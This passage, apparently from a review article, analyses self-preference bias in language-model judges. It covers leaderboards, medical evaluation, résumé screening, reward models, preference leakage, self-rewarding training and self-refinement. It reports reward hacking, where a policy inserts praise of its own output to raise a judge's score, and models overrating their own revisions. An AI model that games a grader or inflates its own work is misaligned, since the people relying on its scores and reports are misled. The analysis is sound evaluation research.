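where n is the number of models and d is how many places each one moves between the rankings. Suppose that one developer has four of the 20 models and that each of them ranks three places too high, pushing three rivals down by one place. Σd² is then 4 × (9 + 3) = 48, and the correlation is 0.964. A benchmark could therefore move all of one developer's models up three places and still match the human ranking better than Arena-Hard did.

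OpenAI's models are also the most common judges in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. Judges from OpenAI appeared in 90 of them (67%), from Google in 35 (26%) and from Anthropic in 27 (20%). GPT-4o was the most common single judge, appearing in 34 studies. Only eight studies used what the reviewers call calibration, which includes swapping the order of answers and testing for self-preference.

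Li and colleagues write that most studies used judges from several developers, but by their counts, the average study used only 1.6 of the six most common developers. A smaller review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), found GPT models among the judges in 36 of 49 studies. In 27 of those 36, GPT models were the only judges.

These counts don't show how often a judge graded models from its own developer. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded answers by Google's AI. The greater concern in the smaller review is a GPT judge grading clinical text by another GPT model, since models in the same family may miss the same kinds of error. If every system being compared made the same errors, the ranking might still be correct, but a hospital checking whether one system is safe would get a score that is too high.

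### Twelve models that rank one another

A leaderboard can also have the models grade each other. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers* (an earlier version called the method PeerRank), tried this with twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and scored every answer from 1 to 10. The answers appeared in random order, without the models' names. A model's final score was the average of the scores the other eleven gave it.

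Most models scored their own answers higher than the other eleven did, though for several the gap was close to zero or negative. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that the gap reflects both self-preference and leniency.

Leaving out self-scores makes little difference when there are many judges. With twelve, a model that overrated itself by 0.6 points would raise its own average by only 0.05. A model can also still gain by marking down its rivals, because those scores count. If it marked every rival down by one point, each rival's average would drop by 0.09 and its own would stay the same. Harsher judges did tend to get higher scores, as this would predict (the correlation between generosity and score was −0.69), but the effect was probably small, since no model moved more than two places when the researchers adjusted for each judge's severity.

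Margalit and colleagues checked the scores against accuracy by having the models grade one another and themselves on two tests with known answers. On TruthfulQA, accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with the scores from other models and 0.54 with the models' scores for themselves. This gap is weaker evidence against self-grading than it appears, because an average of eleven judges is steadier than one judge's score. Each self-score also comes from a different judge, so differences in leniency would distort the ranking even if no model favoured itself.

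The scores were less reliable on questions the models wrote. One of the researchers rated 540 answers to these questions, and the ratings correlated at only 0.52 with the models' average scores.

The ranking also depended on how the leaderboard combined the scores. When Margalit and colleagues turned the same judgments into Elo ratings, updating them one comparison at a time, the order of the models changed. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.755, which for twelve models corresponds to a typical move of more than two places. Ratings updated this way depend partly on which comparisons come last, so putting the same judgments in a different order could change a close result.

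AutoBench runs a larger contest of the same kind. In its fourth run, 21 models graded answers from 33 models, and GPT-5.1 finished just ahead of GPT-5, with Gemini 3 Pro third. On a panel that large, one model's preference for itself has little effect on the ranking. But a developer with several models on the panel could still benefit if they favour one another's answers.

### Leaderboards based on human votes

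Arena, the website once called Chatbot Arena, avoids self-preference because its best-known rankings come from human votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models almost daily in October 2026. The main drawback of voting is cost. In 2024, LMSYS put the cost of an Arena-Hard run at $25 per model. It said that ranking a model by votes took more than 10,000 prompts and called the cost "very high".

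Developers can also game leaderboards based on human votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 2 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found that some companies had tested several private versions of a model and published only the best score. Some companies also got more of the site's data than others, which could help them train models to please its voters.

Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score inflates its rating, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten such versions, and chance alone gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. A biased judge would have to record a win rate of 52% instead of 50% to inflate the rating by the same amount.

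### Résumés rewritten by the screener's own model

Employers use language models to screen job applications, and many applicants use them to write the applications. An applicant who happens to use the same model as the employer could benefit from the model's self-preference.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for self-preference with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. Each of nine models read every résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The same model then chose the stronger of its own summary and the human one, presented in random order. It saw only the two summaries because the rest of the résumé was identical.

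The bias measure is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the other. GPT-4o's score of 97.6 points therefore means it chose its own summary 98.8% of the time.

Some of this preference could be fair, because the model's summary may simply be better written. Xu and colleagues fitted a regression that adjusted for features such as length, tone and grammar, and for how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. If β is the remaining effect of the judge having written the summary, the adjusted bias is

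(e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

GPT-4o had a β of 2.305 and an adjusted bias of 0.82. This corresponds to choosing its own summary 91% of the time when the two summaries are equal on everything the researchers measured.

| Judge | Own summary against human one, unadjusted | Adjusted for quality | Own polished version against human original, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 points | 81.9 | 48.7 |
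| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 63.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | −5.9 |

The adjustment probably misses an important difference in content. In one of the paper's examples, the applicant's own summary describes them as friendly and good at solving network problems. GPT-4 Turbo's version adds a degree, a second language and top customer satisfaction ratings, all taken from the rest of the résumé. A recruiter who saw only the two summaries might well choose the second because of these details, which measures of tone and grammar wouldn't capture. The adjustment for GPT-4o also depends on very few cases, since the model chose the human summary in only about 27 of the 2,245 pairs.

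The last column comes from a better test, in which the models only polished the applicant's summary and were told not to add or remove facts. The bias was smaller for nearly every model but stayed between 47 and 69 points for the six larger ones. Polishing may still improve a text in ways the adjustment misses. Xu and colleagues also hired 18 people to compare summaries, and the three models checked this way still tended to choose their own summary when people preferred the human-written one.

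### A preference for machine-written text in general

A model that chooses its own summary over a human one may favor machine-written text from any model. In 2025, Laurito and colleagues reported such a preference in several kinds of decision. Testing whether applicants gain from using the screener's own model, rather than just any model, requires comparing summaries by different models.

Xu and colleagues made this adjustment for quality with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and the large advantage mostly disappeared. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summaries over its own in 70% of pairs, more often than DeepSeek did (64%). After the adjustment, DeepSeek favoured its own summaries over both rivals' by 12 and 15.5 points, and Llama had hardly any preference. When the researchers used human judgments of quality instead, none of the three showed a statistically significant bias, though the margins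 of error were wide. For Llama against GPT-4o, the 95% interval ran from −22 to +47 points.

With polished summaries, GPT-4o preferred both rivals' versions to its own, by 21 and 25 points after adjustment. An applicant screened by GPT-4o would therefore have gained a lot by using a language model, but would have done better with either rival than with GPT-4o.

This also limits what the study's best-known result can show. Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, 30 times each. In each run, the screener was given two summaries for each of five candidates, one written by a human and one by the screener itself, and chose four of the ten. They report that candidates who used the screener's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in sales and accounting and the smallest in agriculture and the car trade.

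Those percentages seem to be differences, because the paper's chart plots the machine-written percentage minus the human one. If both are shares of the four places, a 60% difference means that machine-written summaries took 3.2 places on average and human ones took 0.8. That four-to-one ratio would be a much larger effect than "60% more likely" suggests. But the pool included no other model's summaries, so the simulation can't separate self-preference from a general preference for machine-written text.

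### When every applicant uses a language model

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) compared only AI-written cover letters in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote a cover letter for each of the same 500 candidate-job pairs, and nine of them then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Because every model wrote for the same candidates, differences in qualifications could not explain why one model's letters scored higher than another's.

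When the screeners saw both the CV and the letter, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored applications with its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates. The difference was 0.19 for GPT-5-mini, 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and about zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. Pagan and colleagues call this self-preference, but other screeners also gave the first three models' letters higher scores. When each screener is compared with the other eight, as in the fixed-answer design, the advantage falls to about 0.14 points for DeepSeek, 0.08 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini. Judged on their CVs alone, well-matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones.

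When Gemini 3.5 Flash saw only the letters, it had the strongest preferences of the nine screeners, ranking its own letters and those of the related Gemini 3 Flash about two places above the middle of the eleven. When it also saw the CV, its preferences were the weakest. An employer can't assume that a screener's bias in one setup will carry over to another.

Pagan and colleagues also calculated how many good candidates could lose their places in the top half of a ranking. Each screener ranked the 50 candidates for a job by CV alone and split them into a stronger and a weaker 25. The researchers then gave all the stronger candidates letters by one model and all the weaker candidates letters by another, and counted how many of the weaker ones moved into the top half. About 8% of the stronger candidates lost their places even when everyone used the same model. In the worst combination, with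 Llama 3.1 8B writing for the stronger candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones, another 7.3% lost theirs, or 1.8 of the 25. For some screeners and combinations, the additional loss reached 3.2 candidates.

Self-preference accounts for little of that loss, because all nine screeners gave low ratings to the small Llama model's letters. The scenario is also extreme, since real applicants wouldn't divide so neatly by tool. Pagan and colleagues argue that the harm would fall on people who can't afford paid models and have to run a small one on their own laptop. Many of those people could use a free chat assistant instead, so the disadvantage may be less common than they suggest.

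The screeners gave higher scores to letters that closely matched the job advertisement and were easy to read. Measurable features of this kind explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as knowing which model had written the letter. This fits better with the writer and judge sharing preferences than with the judge recognizing who wrote the letter. It also means that an applicant could gain much of the advantage by editing the letter, whichever model wrote the first draft.

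## Effects on training with AI feedback

When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, the judge's bias can change how that model writes, whereas on a leaderboard it only puts models in the wrong order.

### How verdicts become a training signal

Training on AI feedback starts with a set of prompts. One or more models write candidate answers to each prompt, and a judge compares or scores them. Developers often use the comparisons to train a reward model, which reads an answer and gives it a number. Many reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is

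σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy, to make answers with high rewards more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one. Developers can also have a judge score each new answer against a rubric while the policy trains.

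The effect of self-preference depends on which models wrote the candidate answers. If the answers come from several models, including the judge, the judge can choose its own over the others, and training then rewards whatever distinguishes the judge's answers from the rest.

When a model judges a set of answers that it wrote itself, self-preference affects training only if it raises some scores more than others. Suppose the model scores eight of its own answers and gives each 0.2 points more than it deserves. A common form of reinforcement learning subtracts the group's average from every score, which removes the extra 0.2. An equal bonus also makes no difference in DPO, because DPO compares two of the model's answers with each other. The answers most likely to get a larger bonus are those whose wording is most familiar to the judge.

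In self-refinement, which involves no training, a model writes an answer, criticises it, revises it and decides whether the revision is better. Self-preference can lead the model to keep a revision that is no better than the original.

### A reward for writing like the judge

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 pairs, each with one answer by the judge and one by another model, and the two answers are always equally good. The judge chooses its own answer in 6,000 of them. To reproduce that 60%, a Bradley-Terry reward model has to learn an average gap of

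r_own − r_other = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

An unbiased judge would have produced a gap of about zero, so the whole 0.41 gap comes from the judge's preference for its own answers. If the other model wrote an answer good enough to win 60% of fair comparisons against the judge's answer, the reward model would rate the two as equal.

The reward model's input doesn't identify who wrote an answer, so it can learn the judge's self-preference only from features that distinguish the judge's answers from a rival's, such as layout or stock phrases. A policy that adopts those features will earn the higher reward, whichever model it started from.

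Reinforcement learning can turn a modest gap in reward into a large change in behaviour. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 in favour of the judge's style multiplies the odds of writing in that style by about 58, so a model that began by writing like the judge 10% of the time would end up doing so about 86% of the time. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, and differences in quality also affect the reward, so the example shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

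Some evidence supports the first step, from skewed data to a skewed reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined stylistic features that reward models over-reward. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models rewarded features that people slightly disliked. The researchers traced this partly to the reward models' training data.

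A reward model can also acquire this kind of bias without a biased judge, because developers build it from an existing language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared how different reward models ranked the same answers and found that they slightly favoured answers from the language model they were built from. This held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. The training data also had an effect, as reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project favoured Tulu's answers more. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a policy built from the same language model as its reward model may therefore get inflated rewards, but does not report observing this.

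Harm to a deployed assistant from training with a self-preferring judge also seems to be undemonstrated. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which models learn to satisfy their own preferences instead of getting better at the task, but they did not train a model to test this. No published experiment seems to have trained one policy with a self-preferring judge and another with an equally accurate judge that lacked the bias, then compared the two on tasks whose results can be checked independently.

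### Preference leakage

Developers also train models directly on answers that a stronger model wrote. A judge may then favour the trained model, called the student, because it writes like the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this effect and measured it. (They are a different group from the Li, Li and colleagues who reviewed medical judges.)

In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each model's answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from versions of Mistral and Qwen that had not been trained as assistants, so that the copies would not already have picked up another model's style. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the trained copies against one another on requests from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

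For each pair of students, the researchers compared the win rate that a student got from its own teacher with the average of the win rates it got from both teachers:

score for one student = (own teacher's win rate − average of the two) / (average of the two)

The preference leakage score is the mean for the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average win rate is 50%, and the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

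With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen students, the scores for the same pairs were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. Li, Sun and colleagues say that the bias exists in most pairs, but every pair that showed it included Gemini. Like Answer Rank Bias, the measure misses any preference that the judges share, so the low scores for GPT-4o and Llama may reflect a shared preference for similar styles.

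The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral models trained on outputs from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Who wrote the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering different prompts | 22.3% |
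| A close relative of the judge (for example, GPT-4o, judged by GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative (for example, GPT-4o, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong after a second generation of training. A developer could therefore train a model on data from an open model without knowing that the open model was itself trained on GPT-4o's outputs, and a GPT-4o judge would still favour the new model's outputs. The low score for distant relatives is less informative, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were weak judges by then and may often have chosen at random.

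Training a student model on a teacher's preferences led to less bias than training it on the teacher's text. The student was first trained on human-written answers. It then wrote two answers to each new prompt and was trained with DPO on the teacher's choices between them. The bias score fell to 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained on the teacher's own text. This would be expected if copied style is the main cause, because a student trained on verdicts can learn only which of its own two answers the teacher prefers, while a student trained on the teacher's text learns to write like the teacher.

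The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but the students did have distinguishable styles. A small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a later run with Gemini 2.0 as the judge, the preference leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits. Preference leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems.

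Preference leakage inflates a student model's score without making the model worse. It has little demonstrated effect on public rankings. Li, Sun and colleagues compared the ranks of three Vicuna models, which they count as students of GPT-4, on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 and on one based on human votes. The models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher with GPT-4 as the judge, but this difference is too small, and the models too few, to be strong evidence.

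### Models that supply their own rewards

In self-rewarding training, one model both writes the candidate answers and judges them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and repeated the process with the improved model.

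Llama's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.9% before the first round of self-rewarding, 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. GPT-4 was the judge, so Llama's preference for its own answers could not have raised these figures directly. But the grading instructions Llama used gave a point for answers clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective. Some of the gain may therefore have come from Llama sounding more like an assistant, which GPT-4 may also have favored. The method did not improve mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that it mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge.

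*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so the reward depends only on how familiar the answer is to the model. With a penalty of β = 1 for moving away from the previous round's model, each round of ideal training squares the probabilities and rescales them. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first answer's share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This happens whether or not the first answer is right, so training can make the model either more or less accurate.

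In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested several self-generated rewards on maths problems, where an answer key could show whether the model had really improved. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over six sets of competition and test problems, with eight attempts at each problem.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Problems solved in at least one of eight attempts |
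| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's verdicts as a judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| The model's own confidence | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| The answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

If the correct answer to a problem is 15, but the model writes 12 in ten of its sixteen attempts and 15 in three, the majority method gives the ten wrong solutions a reward of 1 and the three right ones 0. The more confident the model is in its mistake, the more wrong solutions the training rewards.

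Even so, rewarding the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.3 points, more than half of the gain from using the answer key. Although average accuracy rose, the last column shows that the number of problems the model solved at least once fell, which is what we would expect if training had concentrated its attempts on the answers it already gave most often.

Using the model as a judge cut its accuracy almost in half. The judge must have preferred worse solutions, because accepting everything would have given every solution the same reward and caused no change. The judge was a small maths model with no special training for the role, so the result may reflect poor judgement more than self-preference. When Tan and colleagues instead trained two copies of the model on different problems and combined their answers to set the rewards, accuracy reached 37.5%. This supports their diagnosis that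 the problem comes from tying the reward to one model's confidence.

A stronger judge might avoid the collapse, or the training could improve the judge as well. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes meta-rewarding, in which the model also grades its own judgments and learns from the result. This could correct careless judgments, but a preference that the model has when answering, judging, and grading its judgments would probably remain.

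*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own outputs and found that their traits usually stayed the same or faded. When a trait did grow stronger, repeating the experiment with a different random seed generally removed the effect. Models whose traits grew stronger also tended to produce repetitive fragments or strings of emoji, which a developer would notice. However, the researchers say that feedback that systematically rewards a trait can easily strengthen it. A judge that always preferred its own style would give that kind of feedback.

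### Revisions that only look better

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied self-refinement with six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini. (This is not the Xu of the hiring study.) In the main task, each model translated sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. It then listed the errors in its translation, which lost one point for each minor error and five for each major one. Finally, the model wrote a revision and kept it only if its own assessment gave the revision a higher score.

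One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4's first translation described them as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and a human scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation still described four rats with diabetes, though GPT-4 had changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "he added" to "he elaborated". GPT-4 now gave it a perfect score of 0, while the human still gave it −11.

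The researchers define self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its own output and the true score. Most of the experiments used an automatic measure as the true score, but one graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before and after ten rounds. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 points to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9, out of a maximum of 25. Translation quality did not measurably improve, although an automatic measure of fluency went up.

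Some of that growth would occur even with a fair judge. Suppose that every version deserves −11, and that a model's scores vary randomly around −11 with a standard deviation of 3. After ten revisions, the model has kept the version with the highest of eleven scores, and that score will be about 4.8 points too high on average. GPT-4's bias grew by 6.5 points, so keeping the highest-scoring version could account for most of the growth without any self-preference.

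This rule can't explain the bias before the first revision, but general leniency could. In an experiment that helps test this, GPT-4 and Gemini also scored translations from a separate translation system, and scored them slightly too low. After rewriting those translations in their own words, the models scored them too high. Xu, Zhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the rewriting, which made the translations worse while the models rated them as improved.

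They also describe self-bias as growing in self-rewarding training, but they tested only the first step, in which three models wrote up to 32 translations of each sentence and chose the one they scored highest. The researchers trained no model on the chosen translations. Llama 2 7B's bias was 8.8 points with one translation and 20.9 with 32. Picking the highest of 32 uncertain scores has the same effect as keeping the highest of eleven.

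Among the Llama 2 models, the bias of the 7B and 13B versions kept growing in the later rounds, while that of the 70B version levelled off after the fifth. When a separate program supplied the list of errors, the translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini improved over the rounds. In the example about mice, the human score rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1. However, the program had access to a correct human translation, so the experiment shows that accurate feedback helps, but not necessarily that feedback from another model does.

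Self-refinement can also work without outside help when the errors are easy to see. In another task, the models had to write a text that included about 30 given words. By a program's count, GPT-3.5 included every word in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% by the fifth round. It then stopped improving but continued to overrate its progress.

### Rubric graders and outside checks

Rubric-based reinforcement learning usually takes all the candidates from the policy and the scores from a separate judge. The judge's own outputs are not among the candidates, but the policy can learn to produce what the judge scores highly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on training a model to simulate software environments, reports that a policy can learn to raise its score by inserting praise of its own output. Here a judge's weakness changed the policy, though the weakness was taking praise at face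 value rather than self-preference.

When a policy is trained on one judge's scores, a rise in those scores is weak evidence that its answers have improved, so researchers have a second judge score the same answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. This rule makes the panel stricter than most single judges from the start, so a gap between the two scores is not in itself a sign that the policy is exploiting the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead checks whether the gap grows during training. A judge with a fixed bias adds the same amount to the scores throughout, so only a growing gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the judge.

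Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the small model Qwen3-4B-Base trained on medical questions with different judges but the same rubrics. Their paper, *Judging the Judges*, shares its title with a different paper that used padded answers. GPT-4o-mini graded the trained models' answers on the English part of HealthBench, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from an uninvolved developer, then graded the same answers.

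| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |

The policies trained by OpenAI's judges lost the most when a judge from outside OpenAI graded them. GPT-4o-mini scored the policy it had trained level with DeepSeek's, but GLM scored DeepSeek's 2.35 points higher. This looks like preference leakage through rewards alone, since the policies never trained on the judges' text. Each judge was used in only one training run, so the exact differences could easily change.

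A Qwen judge gave the Qwen policy no advantage. The policy trained with that judge ranked fourth of these five by GPT-4o-mini's scores, which is evidence against the concern that a policy related to its judge will benefit from inflated rewards. The training method also subtracts the group's average score, so it would have removed any bonus the judge gave equally to all Qwen outputs.

Preferences about length had a more visible effect. After training with GPT-oss-120B as the judge, 97% of the policy's answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. On a test with that limit, the policy scored 20.8, below the untrained model's 26.6, probably because so many answers were cut off. When allowed longer answers, it scored well above the untrained model.

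Much of the improvement from rubric training remains under independent grading. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a judge built on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to train a Qwen policy on science questions, and the policy's score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with GPT-4o as the grader. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the gains remained when two judges from different model families graded the final answers without seeing the training rubric. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), on a task with images of clothing, all four trained models still beat the starting model when a judge from another family graded them.

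Smaller gains are harder to interpret. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a rise from 0.756 to 0.795, measured on the same prompts the researchers had used to choose the best version of the policy. They say their further check was inconclusive and did not isolate how much the policy had adapted to its judge.

A second language model may also share the first one's biases, so a test with an answer key is a stricter check. Liu and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and averaged the results over ten orders of the answer choices. The untrained model got 37.0% right, and the policies each trained with a single judge got between 36.1% and 38.4%. Training on rubrics did little to improve accuracy, but it did not clearly reduce accuracy with any of the five judges.

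## Methods for reducing the bias and how well they work

Most methods for reducing self-preference either change how a judge reaches its verdict or combine the verdicts of several judges. Earlier sections covered two others, replacing a few words of the judge's own answer with synonyms and correcting its scores with a regression on human scores.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In their main tests, Chen and colleagues gave eleven judges questions with checkable answers and made each judge reply immediately with a single letter. In further tests, they let judges reason in writing first and added judges that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of reasoning. When a judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, more reasoning made the judge less likely to choose its own. The researchers suggest that a judge needs more analysis to find its own mistake than to recognise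 a correct answer.

A judge that reworks a maths problem may correct a minus sign it dropped the first time, or it may repeat the mistake and produce a second derivation that supports its wrong answer.

Roytburg and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning using their control, which replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The table compares four judges on MATH500. The differences show how much more often a judge voted for its own wrong answers than for the replacements.

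| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answers: no reasoning | With reasoning | Difference from stand-ins: no reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% | 16.2% | −4.7 points | −7.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% | 29.4% | −3.8 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | 46.6% | +9.4 | +18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7% | 45.9% | −2.8 | +18.4 |

Reasoning halved the small Llama model's votes for its own wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers about as often as before, but its votes for the stand-ins' wrong answers fell from about 40% to 28%, so its self-preference rose. Reasoning apparently helped it find other models' mistakes much more than its own. Roytburg and colleagues saw a similar rise in the Qwen models generally and on MMLU, and they call the benefit of reasoning inconsistent. The runs with reasoning had many more cases (148 for Qwen2.5-7B,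 against 29 without), so some of the change may come from different questions.

Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two newer judges on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. GPT-5 was 1.71 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models at low effort, 1.48 times at medium and 1.60 times at high. The 95% interval at high effort ran from 0.57 to 2.82, so the differences between effort levels are probably noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at low effort, but the same ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56.

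The ratio can rise even when the judge gives itself fewer undeserved passes. Suppose a judge passes 40% of its own failures and 40% of other models' failures, and reasoning cuts these rates to 16% and 10%. The ratio then rises from 1 to 1.6. Reasoning would still be worthwhile, but it would leave the judge's own model with an advantage over its rivals. It also requires a longer reply for every verdict, perhaps several hundred tokens instead of one letter.

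### Choosing a judge that tests as fair

If judges differ in how much they favour themselves, one could test several and use the fairest. Yang and colleagues built a test for this purpose from pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored almost equally. A judge sees each pair in both orders, and its choice counts only if it picks the same answer both times. The measure is

bias = ρ_own − ρ_null

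Here ρ_own is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times. The baseline, ρ_null, comes from pairs of other models' answers. The researchers choose beforehand one answer in each pair as the target and count how often the judge picks it both times.

LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, giving it a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%, giving it a bias of −22.9 points.

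Thirteen of the 20 models could reliably recognise a clearly better answer. Only three of these (DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi-Linear-48B) had a bias within eight points of zero. Four favoured other models' answers by more than eight points, and six favoured their own by more than eight points (LongCat-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3 27B, Grok 3 Mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B). Yang and colleagues call these six "Machiavellian judges", which suggests scheming, something the test doesn't measure. They advise checking a judge's bias separately from its ability, which seems right.

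Contrary to their claim, subtracting the baseline does not remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, because the target in a baseline pair is chosen arbitrarily. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, whoever wrote it, and its own answer is the longer one in 75% of pairs. ρ_own is then 75%. The target in a baseline pair is the longer answer only half the time, so ρ_null is 50%, and the judge's measured bias is 25 points even though it ignores authorship. The baseline corrects for judges whose choices change with the order of the answers, but not for a preference for traits that are more common in the judge's own answers.

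A judge may also be fair on one task but not on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself least in this test, yet in Pombal and colleagues' programming tests it passed its own failed answers 1.78 times as often as those of unrelated models. A developer who wants a fair judge of code therefore has to test candidates on code. Such a test is fairly cheap. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to score all 2,000 answers with GPT-5 and Gemini, not counting the judges' own verdicts, and estimate that human scoring would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

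### Judging one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on at least three of the five wins overall. A judge's preference for the layout of its own answer might sway a general verdict, but layout has little to do with which answer is more accurate.

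The paper tests this method on LongCat-Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models, and reports an average reduction in bias of 31.5%. Most of that comes from LongCat-Flash, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9. The paper's wording suggests that 31.5% is the fall in the four models' average bias, in which case the other three models' average bias fell by only about 10%. If it is instead the average of the four models' percentage reductions, the other three fell by about 19% on average. Either way, those three models would still favour themselves by about 15 points or more on average.

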